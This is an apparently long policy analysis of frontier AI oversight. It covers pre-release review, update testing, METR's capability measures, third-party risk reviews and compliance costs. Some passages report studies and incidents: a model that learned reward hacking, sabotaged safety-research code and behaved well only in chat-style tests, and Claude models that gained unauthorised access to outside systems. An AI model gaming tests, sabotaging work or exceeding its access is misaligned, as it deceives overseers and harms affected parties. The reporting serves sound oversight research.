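OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. If it had 200 billion weights, and each of the 6,000 examples contained 300 tokens, one pass through the examples would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-millionth of 10²⁶. Even if this estimate were a thousand times too low, the training would still be far below any threshold in these laws.

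Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful examples, which a careful developer would not do. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time.

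Anthropic's usual safety training for chats then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. The model would have passed a review based only on conversations. The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, although the model still cheated.

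### Whether a plan can limit these effects

These results count against a plan that tests only what the developer means to change. If the plan allows further training on code and requires tests of coding, Betley's model might fail because its code was insecure, but a model that had learned to cheat could score very well. The plan would also need a fixed set of tests on unrelated behaviour, covering both conversations and tasks where the model acts as an agent. The developer would run all of them after any training, however small, and compare the results with those of both the originally reviewed version and the previous version.

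Such a plan would probably catch the kinds of spread that researchers already know about. Computers can run most of the tests, so the plan need not delay a release by much. The plan could not rule out a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, as the GPT-4o case shows, or one that appears only after a secret phrase. The FDA can approve a plan for Fibresolve because the most important ways it could fail are fairly clear beforehand. For a frontier model, an approved plan can give only the much weaker, though still useful, guarantee that certain tests take place and that an update that fails them is not released.

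The plan could also limit how many people are exposed to an unexpected fault. The developer might release an update to 1 percent of users first, decide in advance which results would halt the release, and keep the old version ready to restore. User approval may be a poor measure for this purpose, because the users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the model despite its fault. Like other ways of observing a model in use, a gradual release also offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

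A short training run can easily weaken a model's refusals, but it is less likely to teach the model much new biology. If testers have found that a model without safeguards cannot give expert help with a virus, that should usually still be true after a small update, but the model may no longer refuse such requests. A regulator could therefore require a new test of dangerous abilities after a new model, extensive reinforcement learning, a large increase in reasoning time or a powerful new tool, and leave the developer to repeat the refusal tests after every smaller update. Some small updates may still bring out an ability that earlier tests missed, so the regulator would need to repeat the ability tests occasionally even without an apparent major change.

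This arrangement would make prior approval workable for a minority of updates, if the developer classified its updates honestly. Written evaluations like those under the nuclear rule would help, because an examiner could compare the developer's reasons for skipping a review with what the update later did. The examiner would also need to know about changes that nobody classified. Software could automatically record which weights, instructions, settings and tools were in use at any moment. Such a record would have shown Grok's old instructions and GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning time.

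## Whether pre-release review can keep pace with new models

Even a regulator that reviewed only new models and the most powerful updates would have to finish each review while the result was still useful. In pre-release review, a government or an outside organisation tests a model before its developer releases it. In June 2026 one of the largest developers asked Congress to make such review compulsory, and over the following weeks the US government improvised its own version.

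### A developer asks for aviation-style testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring disclosure. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might well have missed the important dangers. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, removed that uncertainty for cyberattacks, and that biological risks may soon become just as clear.

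Testing before release matters most for harm that nobody can reverse. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) therefore concentrates on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would not cover faults such as excessive flattery, which a developer can usually correct after release.

The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer would publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, whenever it deployed a model materially more capable or less well protected than its earlier ones. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report on its models as a group. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine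 the most capable models, question the company and publish a review.

A government agency could act if the developer had skipped any of this, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for these remedies and might not be allowed to rely on its own opinion of the risk.

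Anthropic's framework is looser than aircraft certification because it sets no minimum testing period and does not require the evaluator to finish before release. The developer would publish the system card when it deployed the model, and the outside review would mainly cover the latest six-monthly report. Unless Congress chose a stricter version, a dangerous model could reach customers before the agency had grounds to act. Amodei's essay describes a stronger system than the framework sets out.

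It is still stronger than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator cannot block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's position may have changed since June. A bill it had drafted leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the draft with the Frontier Act, a bill already introduced in Congress, and judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing Anthropic's draft would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

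The comparison with aircraft is limited because aircraft designs stay in service much longer than AI models. An airline may fly one design for decades, so a certification that takes years is a small part of the design's working life. Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for a year, so even a 30-day review would have lasted about a twelfth as long.

### What the government did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, inviting developers to give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

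Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to the company's release notes.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, argues that OpenAI could hardly have felt free to refuse the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

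By late July officials were close to finishing a framework for the voluntary reviews. Lily Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it might end "weeks of uncertainty", but that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether companies could really decline remained unclear. In August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it in September. On 13 October Adam Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

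Little is public about later reviews. ARI complained in August that releases were regularly blocked, yet Anthropic launched models on six dates between 24 July and 9 November. That is one every 22 days on average, slightly faster than its pace over the year. Either few of those models had to wait, or Anthropic submitted them early enough that the wait didn't delay their launch.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks, longer than either of the government's delays, to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

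| Episode | Who decided on the wait | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | Developer, by agreement | Up to 30 days | The end of the period |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days | Government decision; no public criteria |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days | Government decision; no public criteria |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Six weeks or more | Anthropic's own view of its safeguards |

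### Waiting for tests and waiting for permission

None of these figures measures how long a safety test takes. Officials may have spent all 12 days testing GPT-5.6, or finished in two and spent the rest deciding who could agree to the launch. The 19 days without Fable 5 are just as hard to interpret. The uncertainty Hess described in July was about the rules, so faster testing would not have removed it.

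The two kinds of delay also affect a developer differently. If it knows that every new model faces a 30-day test, it can submit the model a month before the planned launch and use the time to write documentation and fix small faults. It cannot plan for a wait that lasts until officials are satisfied by criteria they have not published. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the restriction on GPT-5.6 on the day of the launch. The 12-day restriction may have disrupted OpenAI's customers more than a scheduled month would have.

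The government had a serious reason to act, because a few weeks of limited access to Mythos would give banks, hospitals and software companies a chance to fix some of their security flaws before attackers could use the model to find them. Congress had passed no law for this, and waiting for one would have left the models in use. Officials could also argue that published criteria would tell developers which tests to train for. Even a critic, the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

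The Center objects mainly to unchecked power. Without explicit authority from Congress, officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders could not tell how much the export controls reflected danger and how much they reflected hostility. The Center imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

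These objections do not depend on how long a review takes. Clear legal authority, published criteria and a deadline for the government's answer would resolve most of them without shortening any test.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by what it calls a time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works on it, which is usually much less.

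In November 2026 METR's Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continues, the growth over t months is:

growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

Thirty days is about 0.99 months, so the exponent is 0.27 and the growth factor is about 1.2. The table applies the same formula to longer periods.

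| Time since the test | Growth | A horizon of 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the June order) | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 45 days (Unicorn AI's notice period) | 1.3 times | 36 hours |
| 6 months (Anthropic's proposed risk reports) | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 300 days (an Indiana rate case) | 6.7 times | 180 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours |

This growth is in the best available models. The weights of the model under review stay fixed, so its test results still apply on the day of release. A 30-day wait for every model would keep the public about a month behind where it would otherwise be, but this delay would not grow from year to year. Rapid progress is therefore a weak argument against a short review before release.

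The speed of AI progress is a much stronger argument against reports that describe a whole company at long intervals. By the time one of Anthropic's six-monthly reports is due for replacement, the best models might be able to handle tasks three times as long as the best models could when the company wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports may have to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

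The trend seems fairly reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. Growth over a year would be roughly 8 times if the doubling time were 10 percent longer and 13 times if it were 10 percent shorter, while growth over 30 days would still round to 1.2 times. The individual horizons are much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and another could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

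Progress on real work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task AI can complete, extrapolated from METR's work, with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas an employee's task often depends on earlier conversations and has no automatic test. Hacking may be closer to METR's tasks, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in worked.

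None of these figures measures danger. A model could double its time horizon by getting better at repairing databases without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon. The harm a model can do also depends on its safeguards, who has access to it and how well the likely targets have protected themselves. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the horizon alone whether a model can do a particular dangerous task of that length, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

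Danger can also increase suddenly while the average rises smoothly. If an attack needs 30 hours of expert work, going from a 27-hour horizon to a 33-hour one might matter a great deal, while the next doubling might add little. Testers can use the formula to estimate how often to retest, but they still have to find out what has changed.

### What testers can establish in a month

A month is long enough to measure some abilities. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first connect the model to suitable tools and try it on a small set of tasks, to make sure a technical fault won't lower its score. They then run the main set, with six attempts per task and about 1,000 attempts in total. In theory this takes a day, but the equipment often breaks and some tasks need repair. Finally, people check suspicious successes for cheating.

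The number of models is a bigger constraint. The average number under review at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of each review. Anthropic launches a model every 23 days, so a 30-day review would mean an average of 1.3 Anthropic models under test. Reviewing models from three developers at that pace would take about four teams of testers. A government could afford that, and it would not need to review every small model in full. METR could not cover everything in the spring of 2026, when it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

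The tests also have to exist before the model arrives. In May METR warned that its time-horizon figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Suppose a tester wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two skilled people attempting each one for comparison. That is 3,200 hours of work, or 80 working weeks, so it cannot wait until a 30-day review begins. AI may eventually help design the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it.

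Deciding whether a model is safe is harder than measuring its abilities, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities and nobody had reported that the model had automated a key field.

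METR published that review 92 days after Opus 4.6 went on sale. A reviewer working before the launch could have run similar tests but could not have observed what happened in use. With only Anthropic's report as evidence, the reviewer would have had to either hold back a model that turned out to pose little risk of this kind or approve it on evidence that METR considered inadequate.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that this risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training meant to make the models behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently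 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This is a worrying reason for a model to be safe, because it weakens as abilities grow. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The terms of the review let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything.

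For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a great deal of private information about how far AI was speeding up its research, but this access helped less than one might expect. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but other scientists cannot check most of the reasons for them.

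In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied that assessment, METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By METR's formula, time horizons would have doubled in that time, and Anthropic had launched models on five further dates, so a warning this late is mostly useful for correcting the next report.

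Some evidence takes longer to surface than any proposed review would last. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company found only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model in February, and METR reviewed the release in May.

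Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. No team of people could do that in a month, so a reviewer would need similar software and have to consider what that software might miss. The case also supports outside review, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

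In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty is scientific. Cotra, who investigates AI risks at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on a company's tests, she argues, may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them, and it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing new evidence that other scientists can examine.

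Whether pre-release review can keep pace depends on the danger being tested for. Within 30 days, testers with a good set of tasks and a version of the model without safeguards can often show that it has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Failing to find the ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better method might have brought it out. Even months after release, METR could not settle with confidence whether the model would misuse its abilities on its own initiative. A longer wait would help only if somebody used the time to develop better methods.

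### Models that developers use before release

A review tied to public release may also come too late, because a developer may use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that, for some kinds of misbehaviour, use inside the company is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than use by customers. This is probably because a model used inside the company may be able to access the code, computers and training runs that produce later models.

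Holding back a release can make this problem worse. If the government delays a model for 30 days but lets the developer keep using it, the developer gets an extra month of work from a system that nobody else has. METR's assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, a month could bring as much progress as two months without AI. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would have the same effect unless the company also limited its own use of the model.

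Anthropic's August report describes a review before the company uses a model internally, and software that monitors the model's work and blocks some actions. But Anthropic designs these checks and decides whether a model has passed. Its proposal to Congress would extend the six-monthly risk reports to any internal model that was substantially riskier than those on sale. A developer that started using such a model just after one report might not have to describe it until the next, by which time the frontier could have advanced by a factor of three.

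ARI's plan, which puts government testing before internal use, would catch a dangerous model sooner, but it would delay research as well as sales.

Another approach is to stop linking reviews to launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, produced through a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what each company was releasing. Repeating this every few months would cover internal models without anyone having to define a launch, although a company could still start using a riskier model the day after an assessment ended.

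In September Amodei committed Anthropic to an arrangement closer to bank supervision, in which outside evaluators such as METR would have ongoing, employee-like access and could examine how the company trains models as well as the finished product. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) responds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges the social ties. A government examiner with a legal right to stay would be harder to remove, though not necessarily better at the scientific work.

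Continuing access could also make a short review before release more useful. An examiner who had followed a model since its training began would already know which tests the company had run, which results its staff had doubted and how the model had behaved when staff first used it. The examiner could then use the final 30 days to study the abilities that had changed most, instead of getting the model to run.

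## Whether heavy supervision entrenches the largest AI companies

Examiners with continuing access would take up a developer's money and staff time, which the largest companies can most easily spare. Critics of heavy supervision therefore expect it to entrench established companies by placing a heavier burden on their smaller or newer rivals.

Heavy supervision could entrench the largest AI companies in at least four ways. First, a report or test may cost a small company about as much as a large one, which could be checked against company budgets. Second, waiting for approval may hurt a challenger more than a leader. Judging that requires release dates and an estimate of the gap between the companies. Third, large companies may persuade officials to adopt rules that suit them. Comparing successive drafts with what each company had asked for would reveal this. Fourth, officials with discretion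 may be more lenient with companies they already know, which nobody can check without a record of how they treated similar cases. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way.

### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose supervision costs every developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and outside reviewers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it. A company with $100 million would spend 20 percent, which could easily be more than its profit.

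If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, so the rule slightly favours it over the large one. But a company with $490 million in revenue also pays nothing, and at $510 million it would owe the full $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it must add $100 million in sales, reaching $590 million, before its profit returns to what it was at $490 million.

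A fast-growing AI company might pass through that range in a few months and hardly notice. A slower one has a reason to limit its growth or sell itself to a company that already pays the $20 million. A sale would make the industry more concentrated, although the exemption was meant to protect small companies.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a revenue threshold of $500 million. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) explains that SB 53 places heavier duties on developers above the threshold than on those below it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates. A start-up that belongs to a large group therefore faces the heavier duties even if its own sales are small, and a growing company gets some time to prepare.

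Computing thresholds have a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below the threshold by choosing a convenient way to count operations. Regulators would then have to audit training records to catch them, which would burden companies and officials without making any model safer.

### What compliance seems to cost

Published estimates are scarce, and most are poor. Nobody appears to have published one for what SB 53 costs a company.

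Will Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act, used several language models to make a rough estimate, from the bill's text, of the hours a frontier developer would need to comply (*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. That is at most 0.6 percent of revenue for the $100 million company and about 0.1 percent for a company at the $500 million threshold.

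These numbers individually deserve little trust, because they are language models' guesses and New York has since amended the law. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an earlier exercise of the same kind, used language models to estimate the first-year work under a Californian risk-assessment rule and got anywhere from 90 to 580 hours, against an official estimate of 120. But Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to understate its cost. Even if the true cost were five times his highest figure, it would be under $3 million.

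The EU's code of practice gives no estimate of compliance costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also reports an official German estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for high-risk systems, which fall under a different part of the law.

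The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which is based on a strict draft of the Act from the European Parliament. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
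|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible and recommends stricter rules, but its own figures support part of the critics' case. Between the top and bottom rows, investment grows 33 times while the cost of compliance grows only 1.7 times. Compliance therefore takes up a share of investment about 19 times as large for the smallest developer as for the largest, though that share is still little more than 1 percent. The figures are from 2023 and cover a draft that never became law in that form. At the time, outside evaluators were mostly academics and nonprofits that did not charge market rates.

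Heavy supervision would cost much more than paperwork. Suppose a developer paid, through fees, for 12 resident examiners, about as many as the fictional Unicorn AI has, and needed 12 employees of its own to answer their questions. If each of those 24 people cost $500,000 a year, the bill would be $12 million a year before any testing. That is 12 percent of the training budget for a developer that only just meets ARI's threshold of $100 million a year in training spending, and 1.2 percent of the research budget for one that only just meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending. The cost argument therefore looks weak against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it is fairly strong against resident examiners unless the law reserves them for companies that spend several hundred million dollars or more.

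### Whether computing costs make compliance trivial

Thomas, who proposed the industry body modelled on FINRA, argues that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run. Compliance costs of $20 million would add about 0.3 percent to that total, an amount that a company able to raise $6 billion could also cover.

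Thomas is right about companies that train a frontier model from scratch this year. His answer works less well for those that follow a little later. In a 2024 report on trends in computing, the think tank CNAS (2024) projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, through better hardware and better methods. That implies:

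cost after t years = original cost × 1000^(−t / 5)

At the projected rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $250 million after one year, $63 million after two, $16 million after three and $1 million after five. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million would start at 2 percent of the training cost and exceed it before the end of the third year. The projection is old and the real rate may differ, but even at half that rate, a trivial compliance cost would become a serious one within a few years.

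Whether the later developer has to pay for supervision depends on what triggers it. A threshold based on the number of operations would miss many of the cheaper models, because better methods need fewer operations. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would cover any company whose model had them, including companies that could not afford the supervision. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because a model that can help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it costs $1 million.

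Companies that adapt existing models are a harder case for Thomas. Cursor built its coding model, Composer, on the open model Kimi K2.5, whose developer, Moonshot, had already paid for the original training. The amended RAISE Act leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But a company that trains the model further does more than that, and JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to add up the computing behind every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

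If that total includes what the original developer used, a start-up could become a "frontier developer" by spending a few thousand dollars on retraining a very large open model. Its low revenue would put it in the lighter tier, and it could afford to publish a report. Under a heavier regime with the same definition, the start-up might need examiners. The EU's guidelines mostly avoid this with their one-third threshold for modifications by other companies.

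### Models that nobody can recall

For developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the biggest obstacle may be recall orders rather than money. ARI's emergency powers include recalling a deployed model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can obey such an order within hours. Moonshot could take down its own service, but it could not recall the copies of the weights that thousands of people might already have. Requiring every developer to be able to withdraw or repair a released model would in practice ban open weights, even if compliance cost other developers nothing.

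Some of this extra burden is justified. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see how they use it, so a mistake before release matters more and it makes sense for regulators to test the model more thoroughly. But the burden would also affect competition among companies that build on or use open models. Cursor can compete with much larger companies because it did not have to train Composer from scratch, and small businesses can run an open model themselves instead of renting one. If testing rules stopped the release of open weights, these companies would depend more on the few developers that sell access.

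There is also less agreement about how to supervise open-weight models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits, covers developers whose models are within a year of the best. It leaves open-weight models aside because their safeguards and governance differ and auditors may not have the same trouble getting access to them.

### What a month's delay is worth

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. It counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of several tests to the day the open model's weights became public. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and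 by 3 December the gap was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

A 30-day review is about a third of the 93-day gap, and a 45-day review about half. But who benefits from a review depends on which companies have to wait for one. The table shows how long Kimi's weights would have lagged behind Fable 5.1 under different rules, assuming neither company submitted its model early to make up the time.

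| Who has to wait | 30-day review | 45-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 days | 64 days |
| Only Anthropic | 34 days | 19 days |
| Only Moonshot | 94 days | 109 days |
| Both | 64 days | 64 days |

A rule that binds both companies equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. But an American law would reach Anthropic and Amazon much more easily than it could stop people downloading weights that a Chinese company had published. In that case the delay would narrow the American leaders' advantage over their strongest open rival rather than entrench it. A smaller lead matters commercially because Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and customers presumably pay the higher price partly to have the best model sooner.

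Raschka's estimate is at the short end. The research group Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can train for public questions. If the true gap is nine months, a 30-day review is about a ninth of it. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private.

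The same delay can hurt a start-up more than an established company. If a start-up spends $10 million a month and has nothing on sale until its first model passes review, a 45-day review costs it $15 million, nearly as much as a year of the hypothetical supervision. An established company keeps selling its previous model in the meantime. For a new company with little cash, the delay may well matter more than the fees.

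### Influence and official discretion

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. They have expertise that legislators need, but they also know which tests they already run. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the law could adopt one company's existing tests. That company would then have almost nothing new to do, while a rival would have to build the same system from scratch.

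Thomas accepts that regulators have found protectionism in financial self-regulation, but he says the SEC has repeatedly judged that the benefits of self-regulation outweigh it. He would let potential entrants and their investors object during public comment, before a rule takes effect. Investors might do this effectively, but a company that doesn't exist yet can't comment, and one with 20 employees may not have anyone to read the draft rule.

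Established interests outside AI could also turn the rules to their advantage. Dean Ball made this argument against California's SB 1047 in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He imagined parents using AI to teach their children at home and a teachers' union pressing the new regulator to act. With few real catastrophes to prevent and worried about its budget, the regulator might start finding faults in the safety documents of the models those parents used. The version of the bill he examined would also have let the regulator change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models at will, and so bring more small companies under its control. His scenario is an argument about incentives and isn't backed by data. One reader replied that, without an agency, politicians would legislate after the first scandal and probably write something worse.

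The effect of examiners' discretion is the hardest of these to judge. An examiner who has become lenient with a familiar company gives it an advantage that a newcomer cannot have. Yet size did not protect Anthropic and OpenAI from the release restrictions of 2026. Both companies got their models released within three weeks, though a company without lawyers and contacts in Washington might have waited longer. The government does not publish when each developer submitted a model and when it got an answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether such companies wait longer.

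### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence from another industry concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has restricted the use of personal data since 25 May 2018. Two research teams studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly when it loads a page, so researchers can record which ones a site uses.

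For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, viewing them as a user in France would. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of outside suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, and the researchers' measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. In advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3 percent.

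By the end of the year both overall changes had disappeared. Concentration in advertising was still 6.3 percent higher than before the law.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to 6 months after. Every web technology supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics. Less popular sites cut back on suppliers more than popular ones did. Sites outside the EU with no EU audience also cut back, although the law did not apply to them.

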